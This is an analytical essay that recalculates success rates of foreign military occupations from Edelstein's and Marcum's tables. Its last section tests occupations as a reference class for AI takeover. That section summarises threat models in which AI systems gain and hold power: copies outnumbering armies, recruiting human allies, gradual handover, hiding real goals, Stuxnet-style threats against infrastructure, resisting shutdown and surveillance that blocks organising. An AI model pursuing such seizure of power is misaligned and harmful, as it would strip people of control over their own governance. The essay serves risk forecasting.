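Payne, in *Deconstructing Nation Building*, argues that even apparent successes owe more to local history and political culture than to the nation-builders. Dobbins and colleagues at RAND disagree. They argue that economic development cannot be decisive, because Bosnia and Kosovo made some progress towards democracy without being rich or united. They add that the basic political reforms in Germany and Japan were in place by 1947, before either economy had recovered. In their view, the successes differ from the failures in the effort made. Per inhabitant, the United States and its allies put 25 times as much money and 50 times as many troops into Kosovo as into Afghanistan.

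Their own figures for Japan do not fit this well. Japan received less aid per person than Haiti and had fewer troops per person than Germany, Bosnia or Kosovo, yet it is one of their two clear successes. Governments also make more effort where they have more at stake. If the Soviet threat made the United States generous in Germany and also made Germans welcome American troops, a comparison of seven cases cannot isolate the effect of that generosity.

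To isolate the effect of an occupation, we need to know what the country would have done without one. Suppose four out of ten occupied countries are democracies ten years later, and so are three out of ten similar countries that were not occupied. The occupations then account for only one of the four democracies. We can't observe West Germany without an occupation, but the division of Germany comes fairly close to an experiment. In 1955 the West joined NATO and the East joined the Warsaw Pact, and each had a government of the kind its occupier wanted. East and West Germans had the same industrial and constitutional history, so earlier development cannot explain why they ended up on opposite sides. Korea, which the United States and the Soviet Union also divided, split in a similar way.

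The contrast between North and South Korea is the best evidence that occupation affects later alignment, and it is considerably stronger than the evidence from Japan alone. But the contrast is between an American occupation and a Soviet one, so it does not show what would have happened if both armies had gone home in 1945. It also supports a stronger conclusion about alliances than about democracy, because South Korea took almost forty years to become a stable democracy.

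### Whether democracy should count as success

Edelstein objects to defining success as democracy. He argues that an occupier's main aim is to protect its own interests and stop the territory from becoming a source of instability. Great powers want governments that do not threaten them, whatever those governments' ideology, and they promote democracy when they think it will make them safer. In seven of his 24 cases, the occupier did not try to remake the political system. After the First World War, for example, the Allies occupied the Rhineland to keep Germany weak, so judging them by a democracy score would hold them to a goal they did not have. Pei and Kasper broadly agree about motives. They say the United States usually intervened for strategic reasons and took up democracy later, partly because it needed public support at home.

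Dobbins and his RAND colleagues could answer that occupiers' motives have changed. They say that the people responsible for the missions in their study defined the task as transforming political institutions. If so, democracy should count toward success even by Edelstein's standard, because it was one of the occupier's goals.

Settling for a friendly strongman may also be a poor choice for an occupier's security if, as Lo and colleagues found, peace with an imposed democracy lasts and peace with a puppet fades. Pei and colleagues draw this conclusion for American policy, arguing that the long-term benefits of democracy outweigh the risk of an unfriendly elected government. The statistical support is weaker than it seems, because victors have imposed few lasting democracies, and the best known, West Germany and Japan, had other good reasons to stay at peace with the United States.

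Another reason to measure success by democracy is that it takes into account the people who live under the occupation and its aftermath. In Cuba, Haiti and Nicaragua, American nation-building gave way to brutal dictatorships that were friendly to Washington. A study of what the United States gained might reasonably count that friendship as a success, but most people in those countries would not have called the result one. Edelstein's definition is the right one for asking whether occupiers get what they want, but judging whether occupation leaves a country better governed also requires a separate democracy score.

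## Checking how the choice of cases changes the success rate

Edelstein puts the success rate of occupations at 29 percent, and Marcum puts it at 40 percent. Both published their full case tables, so a reader can leave out a group of occupations and recalculate the rate. Most of the rates below are recalculations that neither scholar published, based on the two tables and each scholar's own verdicts. As in the original totals, the denominator includes Edelstein's mixed cases but excludes Marcum's three unfinished ones.

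Twenty of Edelstein's 24 occupations also appear in Marcum's table, if we treat the West Bank and Gaza as one case and match the Philippines to the long American entry. Edelstein codes seven of the 20 as successes (35 percent), and Marcum codes eleven (55 percent). The four extra successes are Cuba from 1898, Iraq from 1918, the Saar and eastern Austria. Of the 113 completed entries that have no match in Edelstein's table, Marcum codes 43 as successes (38 percent).

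The two scholars therefore disagree more than their overall success rates suggest. Marcum judges success more leniently, but he also includes many additional occupations that did worse than the ones both scholars cover, and these differences partly cancel out.

### Eight occupations from the 1940s

Eight of the 24 occupations on Edelstein's list began between 1943 and 1945, and six of them succeeded. Of the other 16, only the occupation of France in 1815 succeeded. Edelstein himself points out that the successes are concentrated in the 1940s. Without those eight cases, his success rate would fall from 29 percent (7 of 24) to 6 percent (1 of 16).

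These eight cases also affect his comparison between types of occupation. He distinguishes comprehensive occupations, which try to rebuild a country's political and economic system, from security occupations, which only try to stop it from being a threat. Six of the 17 comprehensive occupations succeeded, compared with one of the seven security occupations, and he suggests that more ambitious occupations may do better. But all eight occupations from the 1940s were comprehensive. None of the other nine comprehensive occupations succeeded, while one of the seven security occupations did. His table is therefore no evidence that ambition helps outside that decade.

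In Marcum's longer list, successes are also concentrated among Allied occupations that began during the Second World War. The Allies, including France and Poland, began 23 of the listed occupations between 1943 and 1945, and Marcum codes 20 of them as successes (87 percent). Of the other 111 completed cases, he codes 34 as successes (31 percent). His list includes several Soviet occupations that Edelstein leaves out, so the pattern does not depend on American occupations alone.

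In the 1940s, the losers had surrendered or collapsed, the victors had enormous armies in place, and the Cold War soon gave each side a reason to stay. It is hard to say which of these mattered most. Edelstein concludes that success depends largely on conditions an occupier cannot easily create. If he is right, a government planning an occupation today should not expect the same results from copying the policies used then.

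### Occupations before 1914

The lists differ most on the nineteenth century. Of the occupations that began before 1914, Marcum codes 22 of 33 as successes (67 percent) and Edelstein codes one of six (17 percent). Their disagreement over Cuba explains only a little of this gap, since Edelstein would still have just two successes in six if he coded Cuba as a success, as Marcum does.

Most of the gap comes from occupations that only Marcum includes. In many of them, an army held territory until a defeated government accepted a specific demand. Britain used Bushire to press Persia over Herat and gave it up within a year. After driving out the Russians, Japan held southern Manchuria from 1905 to 1907 and wanted certain promises from China before it would restore Chinese authority.

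The Chilean occupation of Peru shows how forceful this could be. After the Peruvian government collapsed, the occupiers had an assembly of notables choose a new president, Francisco García Calderón. He stalled on Chile's demand for territory, probably because he expected American support, so Chile dissolved his government in September 1881 and later arrested him. It then found a politician, Miguel Iglesias, who was willing to accept its terms. In 1883 he ceded the province of Tarapacá permanently and left two more provinces under Chilean control for ten years, and Chile began to withdraw. Marcum codes the occupation as a success. Chile got what it had demanded, although Iglesias lost a civil conflict two years later to a former insurgent who had denounced the terms.

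The indemnity occupations that Edelstein excludes explain only part of the difference, since they account for three of Marcum's 22 early successes. The occupier kept the territory in another four: New Mexico, California, Schleswig and Puerto Rico. Removing all seven still leaves 15 successes in 26 cases, or 58 percent.

The large number of short occupations also does little to raise the success rate. By Marcum's dates, 21 of the 33 occupations lasted three years or less, and 15 of those succeeded (71 percent). Of the 12 longer ones, seven succeeded (58 percent). That difference is modest for groups of this size, and early success may be what kept some occupations short, because an occupier that gets its treaty quickly has no reason to stay.

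What the occupier demanded probably matters more than the length of the occupation or the indemnities. A defeated government can sign away a province or evacuate a city in a day, and the occupier can see that it has. Edelstein's early failures include Egypt, the Philippines and the first occupation of Cuba, where the occupier wanted friendly institutions that would last. Edelstein does not explain case by case why he left out Peru or Bushire, though he may have counted some of the shortest occupations as interventions.

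The 67 percent figure is therefore useful to a government that wants to hold territory as a bargaining chip, if it thinks nineteenth-century diplomacy is still relevant, but it is a poor guide for changing how another country governs itself.

### When the occupier loses a world war

Marcum's success rate from 1914 onwards is much lower, at 32 of 101 completed cases. Most of the failures were occupations by states that lost a world war. In the First World War, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Bulgaria carried out 11 occupations, of which ten failed. Between 1933 and 1945, Germany, Italy and Japan carried out 31, of which 30 failed. The two counted as successes are Bulgaria's occupation of southern Dobrudja, which it took from Romania, and Nazi Germany's occupation of Luxembourg.

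Taking out these 42 cases removes 40 failures and two successes. Marcum's total falls from 54 successes in 134 cases to 52 in 92, and his success rate rises from 40 to 57 percent, so this one decision about which cases to count changes the overall result from mostly failures to mostly successes.

Whether to exclude these cases depends on whether losing a war to outside armies counts as a failure of occupation. Marcum counts an occupation as a failure if an armed force drives the occupier out, whether that force comes from inside the territory or from abroad. This is reasonable, since the occupier committed troops and money and gained nothing it could keep. In some cases, the occupation and the defeat were also connected. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war that later ended the occupation, and French railway workers helped the Allies in 1944 by stopping German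 traffic. A government that occupies a country during a larger war ought to include the risk of losing that war in its estimate.

However, defeat would have ended most of these occupations no matter how well the occupier governed. German forces, for example, still controlled Denmark when Germany surrendered in May 1945. In France, the Vichy government gave in to a long series of German demands, yet both German occupations there count as failures because the Allies won.

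The 42 cases belong in the total if a study is measuring how often occupiers end up with what they wanted. If it is testing whether a foreign army can make a local government comply, they belong in a separate category for occupations that ended because outside forces defeated the occupier.

But the victors' successes also depended heavily on those wars, so removing only the losers' occupations makes occupation look more successful than it should. A fairer test is to drop every occupation that began during either world war or in the month it ended, whichever side was the occupier. This removes 82 cases and leaves 52, of which half (26) were successes.

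The success rate across these 52 cases fell sharply over time. Of the 33 cases from before 1914, 22 were successes, compared with only four of the 19 later ones. Six of the later cases began between the wars, and the only success among them was Poland's occupation of Vilnius. The other thirteen began after 1945, and three succeeded (23 percent): Israel's occupations of the Golan Heights and Sinai, and Turkey's of northern Cyprus. All three covered only part of a country. The ten failures include Cambodia, Uganda, Afghanistan and Iraq. Marcum also lists Gaza as four separate cases, which makes the recent record look worse than if he had counted it once.

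The choice of the 42 cases may also affect Marcum's finding that dictating terms to local politicians works best. Many examples of the harsher strategy, which gives the politicians almost no say, presumably come from Nazi Germany. If so, that strategy may look worse than it was because the state that used it most lost the war. Running the regression again without the defeated powers would show how much the result depends on them.

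### How much 24 cases can show

Edelstein tried to list every occupation that met his definition rather than a sample of them, so his count of 7 successes in 24 cases needs no margin of error as a description of the past. Using that rate to predict the outcome of the next occupation does involve uncertainty.

Suppose each occupation had the same underlying chance of success. That chance can then be estimated with a 95 percent interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true chance about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works tolerably well with small numbers, runs from about 15 to 49 percent for Edelstein's 7 successes in 24 and from about 32 to 49 percent for Marcum's 54 in 134. Marcum's 40 percent lies well inside Edelstein's interval, so with lists of this size the gap between their overall rates could easily be chance.

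Both intervals are too narrow because the formula assumes that the occupations' results are independent, which is untrue of occupations that began in the same war. An extreme correction would treat the eight cases from the 1940s as a single success. Edelstein's list would then have two successes in 17 cases, or 12 percent, with an interval from about 3 to 34 percent. This goes too far, since the Soviet occupation of eastern Austria failed and the American occupation of South Korea had mixed results. The eight should count as more than one case but fewer than eight, and we can't determine the number from the table alone.

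Testing an explanation with so few cases is even harder. Fisher's exact test, a significance test that suits groups as small as Edelstein's, counts the possible arrangements of successes among the cases. If the seven successes were assigned at random among the 24 cases, six or more would fall in the 1943–45 group only about once in 760 tries, so the concentration looks far too strong to be luck.

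But that calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, and it doesn't account for how the period was chosen. People single out 1943–45 because they already know the successes fall in those years. A pattern found in a set of cases will fit those cases well, so testing it on them again adds very little evidence.

Edelstein's three causes of success (a perceived need for the occupation, a shared enemy and a believable promise to leave) have a similar problem. He studied the histories before he coded these conditions, and he acknowledges that they are effects of success as well as causes. When an occupation goes well, people become more likely to think they need it and to believe the occupier's promises. A historian who knows that the Japanese accepted the American occupation will find plenty of evidence that they saw a need for it.

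The best remedy is to make a prediction and wait. Edelstein did this in 2004, when he wrote that the occupation of Iraq appeared headed for failure on all three conditions. Marcum later coded both Iraq and Afghanistan as failures. The Iraq forecast should count for more than any single case among the original 24, because Edelstein made it before he knew the outcome. It was a fairly easy test, though, since most occupations on his list had failed outright and the one in Iraq was already going badly. Adding both countries to his table as failures would lower his success rate slightly, to 7 in 26, or 27 percent.

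### Which defeated countries victors occupy

Victors do not choose at random which countries to occupy. Marcum found no occupation in more than half the wars he examined. His theory is that holding foreign territory is expensive, so a victor that trusts the losing government to keep its word will make peace and go home, and will occupy only when it doubts that the government will comply. Wars with easy settlements therefore tend not to produce occupations, so difficult cases are overrepresented among the occupations available to study.

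In 1814 the powers that had defeated Napoleon made peace with the restored French king, Louis XVIII, and relied on the treaty. When Napoleon returned the next year, Louis fled. After beating Napoleon again, the allies no longer trusted the French government to carry out their terms by itself, so they left an army in northern France. The 1814 settlement does not appear in any table of occupations, while both tables list the 1815 settlement as a success.

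This kind of selection makes it risky to compare occupied countries with unoccupied ones. Here is an invented example. A hundred victors each want the loser to keep to a treaty:

| | Losers the victor trusts | Losers the victor doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 60 | 40 |
| Would keep the treaty without an occupation | 80% | 20% |
| What the victor does | Goes home | Occupies |
| Actually keep the treaty | 80% | 40% |

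Occupation doubled the success rate in the countries where victors used it. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row might conclude that it does harm, because treaties held in 80 percent of unoccupied countries and 40 percent of occupied ones.

Statisticians sometimes account for how cases were selected with a two-step model, which first estimates which countries get occupied and then how the occupations turn out. Marcum considered and rejected this approach because several of his main variables, such as the occupier's strategy, exist only where there is an occupation. That reason is not entirely convincing, since the first step could have used other facts, such as how completely the loser was defeated. He instead built the victor's doubts into his theory, and he describes his cases as hard ones. His results therefore apply to occupations that victors thought they needed, and may understate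 the chance of success in a country whose leaders would have cooperated anyway.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Governments presumably avoid some occupations because they expect them to go very badly, and those cases never enter the list either. But Edelstein observes that great powers often take on an occupation because military victory obliges them to, and that the United States could not easily have escaped responsibility for Germany and Japan in 1945. The occupations on these lists are not a fair sample of all possible occupations, but we don't know whether they are harder or easier than average.

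### The missing colonial wars

Neither list covers most of the places where European states and other great powers fought to rule foreign peoples. In *Civilized Barbarism*, MacDonald (2023) assembled 193 cases in which a state took part in a colonial war between 1816 and 2003. He started from the Correlates of War list of wars against opponents that were not recognised states, which Marcum did not use, and added cases from other datasets and encyclopedias. He left out wars still unresolved in 2003 and colonial fighting that was part of a war between states.

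These wars were common. On average about nine began in each decade, compared with five wars between recognised states.

We cannot simply add the 193 cases to an occupation table. MacDonald studied how colonial powers treated civilians, and he did not code whether those powers achieved their aims. A colonial war is also a different unit from an occupation, since one colony might have several revolts during a century of foreign rule, each of them a separate war. Some of the wars were failed conquests, which left no foreign government to assess. We would also count a few cases twice, since the American war in the Philippines and the Arab revolt in Palestine took place in territories already on both occupation lists.

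Still, rough arithmetic shows how much the colonial cases could change the success rate. If we ignored these problems and added all 193 cases to Marcum's 134, the colonial cases would make up more than half of the total. The combined success rate would be 31 percent if the colonial powers had succeeded a quarter of the time, 46 percent if they had succeeded half the time, and 61 percent if they had succeeded three-quarters of the time.

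The true figure probably varied a good deal by period. Of MacDonald's cases, 124 are from the nineteenth century, when European empires were expanding rapidly, and 69 are from the twentieth, when they eventually collapsed. He also cites Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's finding that governments did worse over time in wars against insurgents, many of which were colonial wars. If colonial powers also did worse over time, adding their wars would probably widen the gap between the earlier and later halves of Marcum's record.

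Success in these wars would also need careful interpretation, because a table of successes would not show how they were achieved. MacDonald finds that colonial powers targeted civilians in 76 percent of his cases, compared with 31 percent for states in wars with other states. Common methods included burning villages and destroying food. A colonial government that crushed a revolt this way might well have secured its goal and been counted as a success.

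MacDonald's work also suggests that the choice of cases can affect the result. An earlier study by Downes, which used 84 colonial cases and the same definition of targeting civilians, put the figure at 29 percent, compared with MacDonald's 76 percent. This gap is much wider than the one between Edelstein and Marcum. MacDonald thinks it comes partly from his larger list and partly from newer historical research, which has uncovered abuses in wars that scholars once considered restrained.

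### The recalculated rates

Each rate below uses the verdicts of the scholar named in the first column. The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total.

| List | Rule for choosing cases | Successes / cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelstein | All completed cases, as he counts them | 7 / 24 | 29% |
| Edelstein | Began in 1943–45 | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Edelstein | Began at any other time | 1 / 16 | 6% |
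| Edelstein | Began before 1914 | 1 / 6 | 17% |
| Edelstein | Also on Marcum's list | 7 / 20 | 35% |
| Marcum | The same 20 occupations | 11 / 20 | 55% |
| Marcum | All completed cases | 54 / 134 | 40% |
| Marcum | Began before 1914 | 22 / 33 | 67% |
| Marcum | Began in 1914 or later | 32 / 101 | 32% |
| Marcum | Allied occupations begun in 1943–45 | 20 / 23 | 87% |
| Marcum | Without the powers that lost the world wars | 52 / 92 | 57% |
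| Marcum | Without any occupation begun during a world war or in the month it ended | 26 / 52 | 50% |
| Marcum | Began after 1945 | 3 / 13 | 23% |

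## Applying the record to rule by AI

Some researchers fear that AI systems could one day take power from humans and keep it. No AI system has ever governed a country, so forecasters who want to draw on history have to choose a reference class, a group of past cases from which to estimate how likely a new event is. Occupations are an obvious candidate because they show what happened when outsiders with superior force governed people who had not chosen them. But writers who compare AI with earlier conquerors have mostly used other cases, and no published work on AI seems to use Edelstein's table, Marcum's table or any other list of occupations.

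### What writers on AI have compared it with

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity through numbers. By defeat he means that humans could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". On his assumptions, the computing power used to create the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and recruit human allies. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids isolated and hopeless attacks until it sees a chance to act together.

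These numbers help predict who would win a war, but Karnofsky does not discuss how the winners would govern. Edelstein opens his article with a dispute about how many troops an occupation needs. In February 2003 General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, told the Senate that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand troops. Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, replied that it was not logical for the aftermath to need as many troops as the war itself. Occupation is also relevant to only part of what Karnofsky means by defeat, which includes the case where AI systems kill everyone and there is nobody left to govern.

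Kokotajlo's 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, comes closer to the problem of ruling. His examples are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He argues that none of them was stronger than the rest of the region combined. Each persuaded some people to obey him, won battles with their help and then used his new allies in the next fight. By Kokotajlo's account, 98 percent of Cortés's army were native allies. An AI system could likewise start small and gather human followers.

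When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. He did not know how many had failed in the rest of the world. His three examples show that such conquests are possible, but without a full count of failures they don't show how often attempts succeed. Mexico and Peru were also suffering terrible epidemics of European diseases, which had nothing to do with the conquerors' skill.

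*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay written with extensive help from AI, makes the widest set of comparisons. Its cases include the British in Australia, the Normans in England, the Scramble for Africa, the Manchu conquest of China and the East India Company. It concludes that a more capable newcomer tends to rebuild a society for its own purposes, and that the people already there cannot undo the change. The essay deliberately collects cases in which a pattern has already done serious harm. This is a fair way to show that the worry has some basis in history, but the list can't be used to calculate a success rate because it leaves out most of the failures.

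*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a precedent for a sudden AI takeover that is less like a conquest: the 1973 coup in Chile, which led to 17 years of military rule. It treats the coup as a case of an established system quickly losing control to a hostile group, in a way that was hard to prevent or reverse. Even so, the dictatorship ended after General Augusto Pinochet lost a referendum in 1988.

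Two papers describe ways that AI could gain control without an invasion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes people gradually handing over control through many small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. Eventually, a government could not remove AI from its armed forces without endangering the country. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that governments may bring AI systems into decisions about war because they believe a rival is doing the same, and that the companies selling such systems may have exaggerated the threat.

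*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues that AI systems with very different final goals would all need computing power, energy and protection from shutdown, so almost any of them would gain by seizing resources. A sceptic could object to all the colonial comparisons because colonial powers wanted land, labour and raw materials, whereas software has no obvious use for them and, on this view, no goals except the ones people give it. If the paper is right, colonies run for profit are a better comparison than the sceptic allows.

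### Whether an AI ruler would count as an occupier

Edelstein defines occupation as control by "another state", which would exclude rule by an AI system because no government recognises one as a state. Marcum takes his candidate cases from a catalogue of wars between recognised states, so an AI takeover would be excluded before he applied his five conditions. This obstacle seems fairly minor. The East India Company was a trading firm, yet it had its own army, collected taxes and imposed laws in India. A researcher could reasonably replace "state" with "organised power".

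It is harder to say whether an AI ruler would be foreign. If a country's own companies built the system and ran it on domestic servers, it would resemble the Chilean generals more than an invading army, and Marcum excludes armies that govern their own country. If a single system ruled the whole world, there would be no other country for it to come from.

Marcum also requires ground troops for an occupation. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* discusses Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges while feeding false readings to the monitoring systems. The paper suggests that a more capable AI system could hide in power grids and factories and threaten to shut them down unless people obeyed. A ruler that relied only on such threats would resemble an air force patrolling a no-fly zone, which Marcum does not count as an occupier. A ruler that commanded armed robots or human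 soldiers would meet the requirement. Carl Shulman, interviewed on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, put more weight on cyber attacks. He pointed out that an AI system in control of a country or territory would already have done many things it was not supposed to do.

Whether an AI system governs depends on whether it does the work of government. A system that collected taxes and settled disputes would be governing even if human ministers kept their titles and signed whatever it drafted. Lawyers would have the same problem classifying this arrangement as they do with Soviet control of Poland, where local officials ran the country under Moscow's direction.

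But on the gradual route, governments would have given the system its powers willingly, and Marcum excludes armies that come by invitation, which would remove some of the most relevant cases. In 1644 the Chinese general Wu Sangui opened a pass in the Great Wall to Manchu forces to help him defeat a rebel army. They defeated the rebels and then put their own emperor on the throne in Beijing. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses this as a model for an AI system that people bring in during an emergency and cannot remove afterwards. Marcum's rule would exclude the Manchu conquest because it began with an invitation, just as it excluded the German army in Ukraine in 1918.

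An AI ruler might never claim to own the country, and the same essay argues that it would not need formal sovereignty to become unstoppable. Under Marcum's two-by-two table, a ruler that governs without claiming ownership is an occupier, however long it stays. But his fifth condition requires the occupier to make a political demand that the other side can meet to end the occupation. An AI ruler would meet this condition only if it set terms for leaving, for example by demanding the closure of every rival AI laboratory and promising to step down afterwards.

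Edelstein's test is simpler to apply, at least in principle. A ruler that intends to stay is not an occupier, so most of the AI takeovers that people fear would fail the test. A promise to leave would not be enough to pass it, because, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes, a powerful system might hide its real goals.

If we ignore the problem of statehood, the possibilities sort roughly like this:

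| What the AI ruler does | Nearest past cases | Would Edelstein count it? | Would Marcum count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes power by force and hands it back once people meet its terms | Japan after 1945 | Yes | Yes |
| Takes power by force and soon declares the country its own | Annexations and colonies | No | No |
| Governs conquered territory during a larger war and means to keep it | France under Germany | No | Yes |
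| Rules through a dependent human government and means to stay | Soviet satellites | No | Yes, if it makes a demand |
| Arrives by invitation and refuses to go | Ukraine in 1918, China in 1644 | No | No |
| Makes threats from a distance without governing | No-fly zones | No | No |

Edelstein therefore left out most of the cases closest to a ruler that intends to stay. Anyone who applies his 29 percent success rate to an AI ruler is using a list from which he tried to remove all such rulers.

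### What would count as success

For most occupiers on the two lists, success means achieving their goals and leaving. Neither scholar's method suits a ruler that stays, because both normally judge an occupation only after it ends.

Marcum leaves unfinished occupations out of his success rate, so an AI ruler would be missing from the figures for as long as it held power. It would probably enter them only when somebody overthrew it, and it would then count as a failure. A table of AI rulers that followed his rules could consist almost entirely of failures even if most of the rulers were still in power. The main exception would be a ruler that formally claimed the territory, because Marcum would then close the case and might code it a success, as he did with Germany in Luxembourg.

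An AI ruler's goals would also be difficult to identify. Cold Takes expects victorious AI systems to run the world according to whatever goals they happen to have, which might have nothing to do with human values. Researchers cannot code whether a ruler achieved its aims without knowing what they were. They could instead code whether it met the intermediate needs that almost any system would have, such as keeping its power supply and preventing people from switching it off, but in practice that is close to coding whether it stayed in power.

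Persistence is easy to measure, but it gives very different verdicts from the ones in the occupation tables:

| Case | Verdict on the goals measure | Lasted 10 years? | Lasted 40 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan under the United States, 1945–52 | Success (both scholars) | No | No |
| France under Germany, 1940–44 | Failure (Marcum) | No | No |
| Haiti under the United States, 1915–34 | Failure (Edelstein) | Yes | No |
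| Egypt under Britain, 1882–1954 | Failure (both scholars) | Yes | Yes |
| Poland under Soviet control, 1945–89 | Success (Marcum) | Yes | Yes |
| Goa under Portugal, 1510–1961 | Too early for either list | Yes | Yes |

If success is measured by persistence, Japan, the best-known successful occupation, becomes a failure because the Americans left after less than seven years, as they had planned. Egypt, which both scholars call a failure, becomes one of the clearest successes. Persistence is a reasonable measure for a ruler that wants to stay, though a poor one for an ordinary occupier. Researchers would still have to choose how many years count as success, and lasting that long would not prove that the rule was permanent.

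Low resistance could also be used as a measure of success for an AI ruler, with the usual warning that people may be quiet because they are afraid. The warning matters more for an AI because a system that could read every message might stop people from organising at all. There would then be almost no attacks, whatever people thought of it. Taken literally, a ruler that had killed the whole population would also score perfectly on this measure.

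Measuring success by extraction fits a ruler that wants something from the people it governs. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one commenter suggested that for about a generation a newly conquered region costs at least as much to hold as it brings in. Kokotajlo disagreed, arguing that no city could have afforded to build an empire if ruling territory usually lost money. Another commenter pointed out that the Spanish in Mexico at first kept most of the local power structures and used existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Spain, the commenter added, took a great deal of wealth out of the Americas within a generation while spending little there. The exchange is informal, but it shows how much the cost of rule can depend on whether a conqueror inherits a working administration.

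An AI ruler, however, might not want human labour or taxes. If machines did most of the work, the ruler could leave people poor and idle while taking the electricity and land it needed for data centres. It would extract almost nothing from the population, so a researcher using the ordinary figures would record a failure. A better measure would count what the ruler wanted, starting with its share of energy and computing power. Measuring the country's later alignment with the ruler would be useful only if the ruler left.

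### How the list changes the argument

Whether the record suggests that AI rule would fail depends on which occupations are counted. Most occupations fail in both scholars' full case tables, but excluding the powers that lost the world wars raises Marcum's success rate to 57 percent. Marcum also rates all six Soviet occupations in Eastern Europe as successes, and these are among the closer matches to a ruler that means to stay.

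The argument also relies on two meanings of failure. Someone who says AI rule would fail presumably means that people would regain control. Many of the occupiers on these lists failed in a weaker sense. Edelstein codes the American occupation of Haiti as a failure, but Haitians did not drive the Americans out by force. The United States left in 1934 because it saw no foreign threat that justified staying and conditions in Haiti seemed to be getting worse. An occupation can also count as a failure in his table because it cost more than it achieved, and that kind of failure might not help the people living under it.

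A few thousand Europeans ruled millions of colonial subjects for generations, but this is weak evidence for the opposite view, that a more capable AI system could do the same. The examples usually cited are conquests that are famous because they worked, so they do not show how often conquest succeeded. MacDonald's list of colonial wars cannot be used to calculate that rate, because he did not code who achieved their aims.

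Whether colonial rule counts as a success also depends on when it is measured. Nearly all European colonies in Africa and Asia were still under foreign rule in 1914, but almost all were independent by 1980. Many colonial governments succeeded if success means lasting 40 years, but very few lasted permanently. Australia is an exception because the settlers and their descendants came to outnumber the original inhabitants and never left. Colonial governments that depended on local people to farm, pay taxes and serve as soldiers were less successful at keeping power. Whether an AI ruler would be more like the Australian settlers or these governments depends on whether it would need the people it ruled.

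A reference class for an AI ruler that means to stay should probably start with colonies, annexed territories and satellite states, including the attempts that failed early. It should record whether each ruler was still in power at several fixed dates, and how much force it used to stay there. Nobody seems to have built such a list. The two occupation tables could supply some of the cases, but researchers would have to recode the verdicts from the histories.

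### Whether human rulers are a guide at all

The best reason to use the record is that the people under an AI ruler would still be human. Much of what Edelstein and Marcum study concerns how populations and politicians respond to a foreign power, and some of those responses may not depend on who the foreign power is. Edelstein's conditions could apply to an AI ruler with little change. People might accept one if a disaster had left them unable to rebuild alone, or if they feared a hostile state or another AI system more. They would have less reason to accept one if nobody believed it would ever give power back. Edelstein also argues that long occupations provoke nationalism, and that even a small nationalist minority can frustrate an occupier. People might feel something similar about rule by machines.

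In Edelstein's theory, resistance works largely by increasing the burden of an occupation until people at home want to get out. An AI ruler might have no voters to answer to and no soldiers whose deaths anyone would mourn. If so, the same resistance would put much less pressure on it to leave.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, who can refuse to cooperate. Advanced AI could remove that check by doing their jobs. The paper is about small groups of people using AI to seize power, but an AI ruler that could staff its own army and ministries would also be free of this constraint.

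The other big difference is rival states. Outside enemies defeated Germany, Italy and Japan, but a single AI system that ruled the world would have none, so we could learn little about its prospects from those countries' failures. An AI system that ruled one country might have many outside enemies, including other AI systems. Cold Takes assumes that AI systems everywhere would coordinate against humans, and says that a balance of power between companies and governments would not help if they did. If they did not coordinate, the defeated powers' occupations would belong in the reference class, so the decision about whether to count them depends on a guess about how AI systems would treat one another.

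An AI ruler might also become less like a human one over time. At first it would probably need people to guard buildings, repair power lines and run factories, and those people could strike or desert. The occupation record, especially the evidence on local cooperation, would be quite relevant during that period. But a strike like the French railway workers' in 1944 would not stop trains run by machines.
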